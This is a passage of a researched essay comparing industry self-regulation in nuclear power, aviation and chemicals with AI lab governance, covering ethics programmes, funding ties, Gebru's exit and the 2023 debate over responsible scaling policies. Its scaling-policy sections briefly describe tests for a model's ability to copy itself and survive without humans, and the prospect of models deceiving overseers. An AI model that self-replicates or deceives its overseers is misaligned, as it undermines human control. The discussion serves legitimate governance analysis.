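The National Commission reports that automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer and plants more efficient under INPO. But every utility joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemicals. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. INPO probably deserves much of the credit, but the evidence does not show how much.

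### Aviation: when the regulator's deputies work for the manufacturer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed engineers who work for aircraft manufacturers to approve technical data on its behalf, because it could never employ enough specialists to check every part of a new airliner. In 2011 the National Commission cited this as a good example of government and industry "sharing" experts. It noted that major accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, although flights had increased at least tenfold.

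By then the arrangement had already changed. In 2009 the FAA extended to Boeing a system that let the company choose the engineers who would act for the agency, and these engineers reported to Boeing's managers. They did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, an updated version of Boeing's best-selling airliner. Boeing was rushing to match a new model from Airbus and had promised airlines that their pilots would not need costly simulator training.

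Two of the aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a single sensor gave false readings. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers acting for the FAA.

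Investigators for the House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. At least four of the engineers representing the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

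The FAA had the power to ground any airliner in the country. After the first 737 MAX crash, its own analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the plane. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The House investigators also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists. In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to approve the individual engineers who act on its behalf.

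The MAX case shows that delegated oversight can weaken while the safety record still looks excellent. Accidents were so rare that neither the FAA nor the public could tell from the numbers that oversight had become worse. The case does not show that delegation always fails, because the long fall in accidents happened under an earlier form of it.

### When companies keep their promises

Evidence from a much larger number of workplaces helps explain these differences. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised the government to police themselves, and Short and Toffel examined which of these then complied better with the law.

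Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and also if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. This complicates King and Lenox's conclusion about sanctions and fits Ayres and Braithwaite's view that threats work best in the background. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

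Toffel and Short's companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution afterwards, and that regulators scrutinised them less. Both effects appeared only among facilities with clean records. Scrutinising these facilities less is a sensible way to use inspectors' time, but it could undo the improvement if scrutiny is part of what makes firms keep their promises.

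According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) plans to inspect power plants less often, and its chairman has justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Several start-ups developing new kinds of reactor have hesitated to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-policing body. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme, only one belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. INPO may therefore find it harder to recruit members as the NRC steps back.

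### What separated success from failure, and where AI differs

King and Lenox suggested that self-policing may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", and several of these cases are consistent with that. The NRC could close nuclear plants, and INPO warned it about the worst ones. The FAA had similar power over Boeing but lacked crucial information, while Nader's campaigners had information but no such power.

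Who employed the inspectors also mattered. INPO's visiting inspectors came from other utilities, which would suffer if the inspectors missed a dangerous fault. Boeing's representatives were approving their own employer's aircraft. Their careers depended on Boeing, which would lose money if they caused a delay.

Standards tend to weaken when an industry's lobbyists write them. The National Commission found that the US Interior Department had long turned the recommendations of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby group, into formal regulations. An industry representative told the commission that these standards were increasingly a "lowest common denominator" that almost any operator could meet. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, the US had no meaningful federal rules on cementing a well or testing the cement. California's SB 53 carries a similar risk,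 because it enforces safety frameworks that the labs write for themselves.

AI resembles nuclear power in that only a few companies build the most capable models, and a disaster at one would probably damage the others. But nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions and competed little, so they could lend each other staff and discuss their mistakes. Frontier labs compete for the same customers, as Boeing and Airbus do, so they have more reason than the utilities did to hide a weakness or to hurry.

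Reactors also change slowly, so INPO could build up its standards over decades. The head of ExxonMobil told the National Commission that INPO's methods would be harder to apply to oil drilling, where locations and technologies keep changing. This objection is stronger for AI, since labs replace their leading models within months.

The lack of an agreed measure of harm may be the greatest difficulty. King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because the law required factories to report their emissions and scientists had ranked the chemicals by danger. They warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no common unit for the harm a model causes and no public record of that harm for each company. A lab can report that it has adopted a framework or passed an evaluation, but these are like the management practices in the chemical industry's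 codes rather than measurements of harm. Researchers would have no equivalent of the emissions data to test whether labs with strong frameworks do less harm than labs with weak ones.

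## Company ethics programmes and early AI governance research, 2018–2022

Around 2018, large technology companies began to publish ethical principles and pay for university research on bias and fairness. By 2019, some academics were calling this a way to avoid regulation. Critics later made much the same charge against AI governance researchers, accusing them of serving the frontier labs. Governance research also grew in these years, partly inside OpenAI, and the researchers argued openly that being close to the companies was an advantage.

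### Principles in place of law

Rodrigo Ochigame made the argument most fully in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019). Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, who directed the MIT Media Lab until he resigned over his financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The article begins with the scandals of 2018. In March the public learned that a political marketing firm had obtained data on more than 50 million Facebook users, and that Google had a Pentagon contract for image-recognition software to use in combat zones. In May it learned that Amazon had sold facial recognition to police departments. Thousands of technology workers protested, and campaigners demanded legal limits.

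Facebook announced its commitment to ethical AI in May 2018, Google published its "responsible practices" in June, and IBM released software for detecting bias in September. Microsoft had published its principles in January, before the scandals broke, so those principles cannot have been a response to them. Google also set up an outside ethics council, but cancelled it in April 2019 after an outcry over one member. That month the philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused the industry of "ethics washing" in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019).

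Ochigame distinguished three ways to govern a technology:

1. no legal regulation, which leaves ethical principles voluntary;
2. moderate regulation, which asks for technical adjustments that cost companies little profit;
3. restrictive regulation, which limits or bans the technology.

Ochigame argued that companies tend to support no regulation or mild regulation and to oppose restrictions such as bans. Some big firms may even prefer mild regulation to none, because they can more easily pay for compliance specialists. Facial recognition was the main example. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, banned it, while Microsoft lobbied, most notably in Washington state, for laws that required tests for bias. Such laws accommodate companies, because they can keep selling any system that passes the tests.

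The best evidence in the article comes from inside the Partnership on AI, a group that Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016 and the Media Lab joined. In 2018 the Partnership's staff drafted a statement on a California bill that would abolish cash bail and expand the use of algorithms to decide whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such algorithms altogether. They objected that the draft treated the problem as one that better data could solve, and urged Ito to leave the Partnership. Ito privately agreed that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say", but the Media Lab stayed.

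The final statement acknowledged that many experts think a score alone can never justify detention. Ochigame called this an easy concession, because none of the major member companies sold these tools. But if the companies had no product to protect, profit does not readily explain the weak draft. The staff may have wanted to set a precedent for other technologies, or thought a ban unrealistic. The ethics programmes also did not prevent the four city bans, though nobody knows how many more cities would have acted without the programmes.

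Ochigame did not think the researchers were insincere. Cynthia Dwork, whose 2012 paper helped start research on algorithmic fairness, told Ochigame in an interview that she had long worried about discriminatory advertising. Her managers at Microsoft encouraged the work because they wanted an advertising system "free of regulatory problems". The company could support research that suited it without having to change her mind.

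### Counting the money

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) tried to measure this kind of dependence and compared it with the tobacco industry's funding of science. In 1954, American cigarette makers promised, in advertisements in more than 400 newspapers, to cooperate with public health researchers. They set up a research council that by 1986 claimed to have spent over $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this was good science, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers often chose the projects and refused any that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. Outsiders could prove what the funding was for only after lawsuits exposed internal documents.

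Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for ties to 14 technology companies. Forty-nine of the professors had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015, so Abdalla and Abdalla counted them as ethics researchers. The wider measure in the table below includes company money for graduate study and any past job, even an internship.

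| | Tie | No tie | Unknown | Share of known cases | Share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company grant or award, all professors | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
| Company grant or award, ethics researchers | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% |
| Any financial tie, all professors | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47% |
| Any financial tie, ethics researchers | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65% |

The 97% is probably too high, because a single known tie was enough for a "yes", while a "no" required information about grants, graduate funding and past jobs. At MIT, two ethics researchers with no company grants moved to "unknown" under the wider measure. Ethics researchers were also no more likely than other AI researchers to have had company grants. Of the 83 professors with known funding who worked on AI of any kind, 48 had received one (58%), the same share as among ethics researchers.

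More importantly, the study measured how widespread the ties were but did not test whether funded researchers reached friendlier conclusions. Earlier studies had tested this for tobacco and found that industry-sponsored symposia were skewed and of poorer quality. Of the 17 commentaries on AI's social effects that Abdalla and Abdalla found in *Nature* and *Science*, ten had an author with a financial tie to one of the companies. At NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, only one ethics workshop between 2015 and 2019 had no organiser from such a company, and it featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

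In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla acknowledged limits to their comparison of technology companies with the tobacco industry. They did not claim that technology companies meant to distort research, since no lawsuit had produced documents showing it. They also noted that the four universities they studied were an elite group, that the harms of AI were harder to demonstrate than deaths from smoking, and that most people thought technology companies had done more good than harm. They chose tobacco partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction", because early readers had insisted that peer review was enough protection. Mohamed Abdalla also disclosed an internship at Google, which would have counted as a tie in his own study. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) still carried the comparison into the debate over AI safety law in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*.

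### Timnit Gebru and the limits of criticism from inside

On 2 December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, announced that the company had forced her out. She had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google already used one in its search engine. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the draft warned about the energy such models consume, biased training data too large for anyone to check, the neglect of other kinds of research, and how easily fluent text can fool people.

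Fast Company reported that Google wanted the authors to retract the paper or remove the names of its employees, and Gebru refused. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that she had threatened to resign unless the company met certain conditions, and that it had accepted her resignation. Gebru said she had only asked to discuss a leaving date after her holiday, and Google cut off her email before she returned.

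Dean's stated objections were that the paper ignored relevant research, such as work on making models more efficient, and that the authors had given Google one day to review it. The draft had 128 references and mentioned some of that work. A Google researcher in Montreal said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". Leaked documents that Abdalla and Abdalla cite also show Google telling its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. The dispute also involved an email Gebru had sent colleagues, in which she said she felt "constantly dehumanized" at Google, as Desmond (2020) reported in *Google Wades Into Controversy with Dismissal of AI Ethicist Timnit Gebru*.

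More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest. According to NDTV, Google's chief executive promised to grade executives on diversity goals and hire more human resources staff. Dean apologised for how he had handled her exit. In February 2021 Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, and reorganised the group. Kahn (2021) expected this to deepen doubts about the company's commitment to ethical AI.

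Whichever account of the resignation is right, Google could decide whether its employees' names appeared on a paper about its own products, and Gebru could not appeal to anyone outside the company. Emily Bender, a co-author with tenure at the University of Washington, could speak freely, but she declined to name the remaining Google co-authors for fear of repercussions. She also worried about "a chilling effect" on later research, which would be hard to detect because it would consist of papers nobody wrote. The case is weaker evidence about academics with company grants, whom Google could not dismiss.

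### Governance research in and around the labs

AI governance research came mostly from people worried about the catastrophic risks of future systems. Their main funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of its safety and governance work.

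Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) said the main benefit would come from the partnership, not the money. Open Philanthropy expected to influence OpenAI's approach to safety, meet leading researchers, learn where the technology was going and make safety work more respectable. It also thought that if AI transformed society within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that only studied the risks.

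Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, replied that OpenAI was really getting an endorsement. He called the deal "mutual validation" and calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. This was an early form of the charge that safety researchers legitimize the labs, made from within their own circle two years before Ochigame's article. The two organizations also had close personal ties, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. Karnofsky shared a house with the OpenAI researcher Dario Amodei and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The siblings later co-founded Anthropic.

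Most of the new research took place outside the companies. Open Philanthropy funded Allan Dafoe's work at Yale in 2017 and at Oxford in 2018, where he founded GovAI. In 2019 it backed the new Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which advises governments. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists one grant in 2016 that went almost entirely to AI governance, and 14 in 2020. OpenAI is the only frontier lab on the list. The institutes were therefore tied to the labs mainly by a shared funder and shared staff, and much less by company money.

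Open Philanthropy was also unsure whether strict regulation would help. Tighter rules in America and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or they might shift development to countries with lower safety standards. It used an example to show why such doubts matter. A grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, is worth 40 units on average. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its value falls to 20. A funder that reasons this way will prefer research and training to campaigns for strict laws, even if it isn't trying to please a lab.

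OpenAI had its own policy researchers. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that competition might push companies to spend too little on safety even if each would prefer to be careful. Cooperation is easier, they argued, when companies trust each other, gain a lot from mutual caution, lose little if a rival cheats, gain little by cheating themselves, and all suffer if everyone cuts corners. They recommended joint research, more openness to oversight and incentives to follow safety standards. Their demanding definition of responsible development included a willingness to delay a release or abandon a project. But they focused more on how companies could come to want this than on how anyone could force them to do it.

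In a February 2019 interview for 80,000 Hours, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, OpenAI's policy director Jack Clark argued for access to policymakers. He said that companies usually sent lobbyists who did not understand the technology to meet officials, and that their engineers did not understand government. Clark spent about half his time explaining technical trends to policymakers, who he said rarely heard a coherent account of what was coming.

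The critics largely accepted that knowledge about AI was concentrated in the companies. Abdalla and Abdalla wrote that critical research was nearly impossible without access to systems that companies protect as trade secrets. They wanted laws forcing companies to admit independent academics, whereas the governance researchers collaborated with the companies or joined them. Later career moves show that both sides had a point. Miles Brundage left OpenAI and wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him, though he thought some limits were reasonable. Dean Ball joined the company in 2026 because he had concluded he could not think clearly about a frontier lab from outside, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

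### A market for regulators

The most ambitious early proposal from a lab was a plan for private regulators. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed that it work as follows:

1. A government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which devise their own ways of achieving that outcome.
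3. Every company in the field must hire one of these regulators, but can switch to another.
4. The government checks the results and can revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but all would have to meet the government's standard. They could demand data, order audits and fine companies. Clark and Hadfield argued that this was not self-regulation, because the government would set the goals and no company could opt out. The scheme would constrain companies once it was fully in place.

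Clark and Hadfield proposed a market that would pay experts to leave corporate AI labs and build tools for overseeing them. They argued that public regulators worked far more slowly than AI developers, and that corporate labs had most of the expertise on AI's risks and more money than public agencies. Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation had a total budget of about $6 billion. They suggested that OpenAI's own safety and policy team could become a start-up in this market.

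Clark and Hadfield took seriously the risk that companies would capture their regulators. One of their examples was credit rating agencies, which are paid by the companies whose bonds they rate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. American financial rules relied on these ratings, but the government barely supervised the agencies. Clark and Hadfield also discussed the Boeing 737 MAX, and concluded that private regulators need a public overseer with enough money and independence to resist capture. They were more hopeful about medical devices, where five countries accept safety audits by private firms and officials audit those firms. The number of manufacturers taking part grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, though it was too early to say whether the devices were safer.

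Clark and Hadfield's plan for a market for regulators is a poor fit for frontier AI. They conceded that the market could fail if only two or three companies built a given type of AI, because the regulators would have too few customers. The plan also needs a measurable outcome, which frontier AI lacks. In their worked example, commercial drones, an overseer could count how often attackers fooled the software. Both problems still apply to the version revived in 2026.

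Clark and Hadfield also suggested that, if legislators did nothing, companies could form a consortium to act in the government's place. It would write the criteria and authorise the first regulators, which could include units of the member companies subject to independence rules. The consortium would plan to transfer control to a public agency once the system had been shown to work. Until then, the companies would set their own standards, and they would have no legal duty under the plan to hand over control.

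## The first scaling policies and the dispute over them, 2023–2024

In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter calling on labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No lab announced a pause, but researchers in and around the labs produced two proposals of their own. The first, in July, was a plan for governments to regulate the most capable models. The second, in September, was a plan for companies to set limits on themselves, and it started a long argument among people who mostly shared the same fears about AI.

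### A plan for regulation, partly written at the labs

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that the most capable models need rules of their own for three reasons. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning during training, and developers may not notice them until after release. Nobody knows how to reliably stop people from misusing a released model. Models also spread quickly. Meta let researchers apply for access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted it on several websites. Rules that apply only when a hospital or a bank uses a model would therefore come too late.

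They proposed three building blocks for regulation:

1. **Standards.** Companies, academics, safety experts and consumer representatives work out what safe development requires. Governments may later turn the result into law.
2. **Visibility.** Regulators find out what developers are doing, through disclosure rules, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
3. **Compliance.** Developers have to meet the standards. The options run from voluntary certification, through an authority that can fine companies, to a licence that a company needs before it can release a model, or perhaps even train one.

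Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation "an important first step" but thought it would probably not be enough. They compared licensing to the permission governments already require for drugs, aircraft and banks. They argued that licensing only a model's release might not work, because thieves could steal the model before then and companies use new models internally first. Even so, they would reserve licences for the most dangerous activities, and thought licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers too much. Under their draft standards, a company that could not reduce a model's severe risks would not release it and would consider deleting it. Their example was an assistant that could design and order the manufacture of a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic on the scale of COVID.

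Six of the 24 authors listed a frontier lab as an affiliation, four of them OpenAI and two Google DeepMind. Three of the six lead authors were in this group. Microsoft and Cohere, a smaller developer, bring the number of authors affiliated with AI companies to eight, and a ninth worked on the paper while a contractor for OpenAI. Two of the OpenAI authors, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, had helped write the lab's earlier governance papers. According to a note in the paper, authors did not necessarily endorse every claim.

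On licensing, the paper is tougher on the labs than its author list would suggest, since a licence that an agency can refuse is a real constraint. Anderljung and colleagues did acknowledge that regulation can strengthen established firms, as Stigler had argued. They also expected regulatory capture if regulators lacked expertise, and suggested remedies such as a waiting period before officials take jobs in the industry.

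The paper is weaker on timing. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted severe penalties in place from the start, but Anderljung and colleagues proposed that governments begin with standards and visibility into AI development, and add licences only if evidence of large-scale danger appeared and milder methods looked inadequate. They did not specify how much evidence would be enough, so a lab could sincerely support the plan and still oppose every licensing bill as premature.

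### How a scaling policy works

The idea of tying a company's progress to its test results came from ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that later became METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits much of the thinking to Paul Christiano, who founded the center after working at OpenAI, and thanks Holden Karnofsky for help with framing. An RSP states which AI capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would be too dangerous to go on. A good one, in METR's view, answers five questions:

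- Which test results would show that further scaling is, or might well be, unsafe?
- Which protections does the company need in order to contain the danger?
- How will it catch warning signs in time?
- Will it pause if the danger arrives before the protections do?
- How can outsiders check that it keeps its word, and that it doesn't rewrite the policy in a hurry?

METR's main example was biological weapons. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work, the developer would have to prevent anyone from getting such help and stop thieves from taking the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It could not deploy the model, even internally, unless it could prevent misuse, and it would have to stop developing further models with such abilities until it could secure the weights.

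METR also allowed an exception for a developer that thought its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. Such a developer might in some cases continue scaling, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals as its inspiration. ARC Evals published its own account of the idea a week later. Anthropic's policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American system for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are not yet useful for causing a catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars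 in damage. A model reaches ASL-3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows an early ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

Each level has what Anthropic called "an if-then structure". The commitment on self-copying worked like this:

1. Anthropic tests a model every time its effective compute grows fourfold, even in the middle of training, and every three months to catch later improvements. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that also gives credit for better methods.
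2. The test is a set of tasks that a model would have to manage in order to gather resources and keep itself running. An overall success rate of 50% triggers the next steps.
3. If the security measures for ASL-3 are ready, Anthropic switches them on and continues training. These measures should make it unlikely that criminals could steal the weights, and very expensive for a state to do so.
4. If they are not ready, Anthropic pauses training and examines whether the test was too cautious.
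5. If the test was too cautious, Anthropic writes a new one, updates the policy and resumes. If the model really is close to ASL-3, training stays paused until the security is in place. If the model is already past that level, the company locks away the weights and its leaders consider deleting them.

Before a lab can release an ASL-3 model, world-class experts must also spend at least dozens of hours on each kind of threat, trying and failing to get seriously dangerous help from the model.

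The fourfold interval comes with a safety margin. Anthropic aimed to have its tests trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which real danger would begin. If the tests trigger at 1 unit and the danger starts at 6, a model that passes at 0.99 units is next tested at 3.96, two thirds of the way to danger. But if the danger starts at 3 units, the model can become dangerous before that second test. Anthropic admitted that nobody could put a firm upper limit on what a model can do, so the size of the margin was a guess.

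As written, this policy could stop Anthropic from doing something it wanted to do. The company expected the ASL-3 measures to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two, and promised to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also stated that the danger of other companies' models would not make danger from its own acceptable. The one stated exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe.

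However, Anthropic ran the tests, decided whether the tests had been too cautious, and could amend the policy with its board's approval after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it had set up to guard its mission. It had also not yet defined ASL-4, and promised only to do so before training ASL-3 models. The policy therefore fell short of a constraint. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed the British government's support for such policies, called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect", but the company withdrew that promise in 2026.

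### The case for conditional pauses

The argument over these policies took place mainly on two internet forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, in October 2023. Most defenders had a stake in the outcome and disclosed it.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, called RSPs "pauses done right". He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to have that condition written into RSPs. His political argument was that companies and governments will give up possible future profits much more readily than present ones, so they will accept limits on models that don't exist yet. He added that early successes bring more influence, as they do for presidents when Congress passes their bills, and that once most companies have accepted a standard, governments know how to deal with the reckless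 few that haven't.

In Hubinger's account of how this might go well, labs commit to stop at certain capabilities, governments turn the commitments into law, and by the time a model might be able to seize power, scientists can read its inner workings well enough to tell whether it is deceiving them. If they can't, the law blocks further scaling until they can. He presented this as one possible success and did not expect it to happen by default. He thought campaigners for a pause had no such plan, but there were concrete plans stricter than his. Larsen (2023), in *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk*, did not ask for an immediate pause either, but proposed that governments get a clear view of AI development and the power to stop dangerous projects.

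Christiano's defence was more guarded. He thought very good RSPs, properly carried out, might cut the risk tenfold, mostly because warning signs would probably appear before anything catastrophic happened. He did not think voluntary policies could replace regulation, since not every company would adopt one and the public should demand more safety than companies would choose. He thought a lasting, global pause that also covered computer hardware would reduce risk further but was politically unlikely. He believed RSPs would make good regulation easier to pass, and wrote that he would have "significant reservations" about them if he thought the opposite.

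Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, came closest to the critics' position. He was by then married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He put the risk of a world run by AI with the wrong goals at between 10% and 90% if developers soon built very advanced systems using the methods of the time. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause at once, perhaps for decades, and would also stop making more of the most useful chips.

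He worried about a bad or partial pause. He would probably have welcomed an American law against training runs larger than those of the day, even if enforcement was weak at first. He would have opposed a pause by executive order if the next president was likely to cancel it, enforcement was patchy, and it did not affect progress in hardware or algorithms. RSPs appealed to him because people who thought the dangers were distant, manageable or less urgent than competition with other countries could still agree that some test result would justify stopping.

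### Objections and replies

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute replied to Hubinger that a company which pauses until it believes its models are safe faces the same competitive pressure that drives scaling, so it will be slow to pause and quick to resume. He wanted developers to prove to an outside body that the next model would be safe before they built it. Another commenter calculated that if each tenfold increase in computing power carried even a 1% risk of killing everyone, the expected toll of each increase would be 80 million deaths.

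Pause campaigners could also quote a podcast interview from that October, in which Dario Amodei said that the plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". Defenders can read this as a description of good regulation, while critics can read it as confirmation that the plan was to keep going. The quotation can't settle who is right, because the two sides disagree about when slowing down is necessary.

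The most detailed attack came from Siméon Campos, who had spent several months studying how dangerous industries set safety standards and was helping to write AI standards in Europe. He had three main complaints.

The first objection was that RSPs state no acceptable level of risk. American nuclear regulators require reactor designs to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years, and the best plants are about a hundred times safer. Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for what a model can do but does not translate them into a probability of disaster, so nobody can tell whether a model just under a threshold is safe enough. RSPs also do not require a systematic search for unforeseen dangers, although nuclear accidents have tended to surprise the engineers.

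Campos also thought the name misleading and suggested "catastrophic scaling" instead. He had informally asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew to estimate the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. Several gave figures above 1%, with some as high as 5%. Such an informal poll is very weak evidence of the true risk, but it does show that some specialists regarded a system the policy would permit as intolerable, which makes "responsible" a contested description.

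His third complaint was that the policies would give governments a false sense of control. Companies would promote a weak version, and officials would accept it because they could not easily tell it from a strong one and it seemed to involve no trade-off between progress and safety. He was especially critical of METR's escape clause for developers with reckless rivals, because every lab considers itself one of the responsible ones.

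Others had similar worries. In a comment on Hubinger's post, Wasil, an AI policy researcher, wrote that the science of evaluations was extremely young and that existing tests mostly amounted to playing around with models to see what they could do. Oliver Habryka, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, complained that people kept confusing Anthropic's actual policy with an ideal one that existed only in its designers' minds. Mowshowitz would have accepted the name "Conditional Pause Commitments", which at least makes clear to the public what the company has promised.

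The defenders conceded some points. Christiano agreed that critics could reasonably object to calling a 1% risk of extinction responsible, and that the policies' name might be wrong. Hubinger had written that companies could reliably test for dangerous capabilities. A commenter pointed out that users keep finding new ways to get more out of a model, such as asking it to reason step by step or connecting it to other software. Hubinger admitted that his claim was probably too strong, but thought that such tricks usually added little compared with scaling. Another critic feared that governments would mistake inadequate RSPs for adequate ones. Hubinger said he shared the fear, and that advocates should therefore press for stronger RSPs.

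METR revised its text on 26 October, a month after publication, because readers worried that it seemed to offer RSPs as a substitute for regulation. METR, which came up with the idea of RSPs, had originally presented them as a possible middle ground between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry. In the new version, METR stated that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that it did not intend them to replace regulation, "now or in the future". The revision did not change what any company had to do.

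Campos and Karnofsky then disagreed about whom to compromise with. Campos objected that Karnofsky had called RSPs a good compromise with people of different views while leaving out everyone who wanted more caution than RSPs provided. Karnofsky replied that this was deliberate, because compromising with people who wanted less caution was most likely to produce progress. This is a fair tactical point, since only the companies, not the pause campaigners, could block a policy by refusing to adopt it. It also means that the policy's content depended on who could block it, which was much of the critics' complaint.

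Campos's demand for numbers is still reasonable, but it is harder to meet than he suggested. Companies could write numbers down. *Responsible Scaling*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tentatively recommends that the threshold for ASL-3 be a hundred times lower than the one for ASL-4. A company that set ASL-4 at a yearly risk of one in 10,000, before any safeguards, would set ASL-3 at one in a million. But engineers understand how reactors fail, and nobody understands large models nearly as well, as Campos himself stressed. A lab asked to show that its model stays below one in a million would have to make up much of the calculation. Campos would answer that a company that can't estimate the risk shouldn't take it, which turns the dispute over RSPs into one over whether to pause.

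### Profit and the policy teams

In July 2024 Hermle and Leicht argued that what a lab promises in its policy hardly matters, because the cost of staying at the frontier decides what it will do. Training leading models takes enormous computing power that only large technology companies and big investors can pay for, and they will not spend billions on a developer that might withhold the resulting model for altruistic reasons. A lab that means to keep its promises whatever the consequences will therefore lose its funding to one that doesn't. Their main evidence was the failed attempt by OpenAI's nonprofit board to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, when Microsoft nearly took over most of the company's staff and computing power within days.

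They doubted three things that safety advocates had put hope in. Unusual corporate structures, they argued, would survive only until they got in the way of profit. An RSP would last only as long as the company's leaders wanted it to, and Meta, which had not published one, seemed to have suffered no harm. They considered the labs' policy teams lobbyists, however sincere their members, because no company would keep paying a department to design rules that hurt it. In other industries, they noted, people don't usually think a campaigner who joins a corporate lobbying team is still serving the cause. They exempted technical safety research, since companies also want reliable products.

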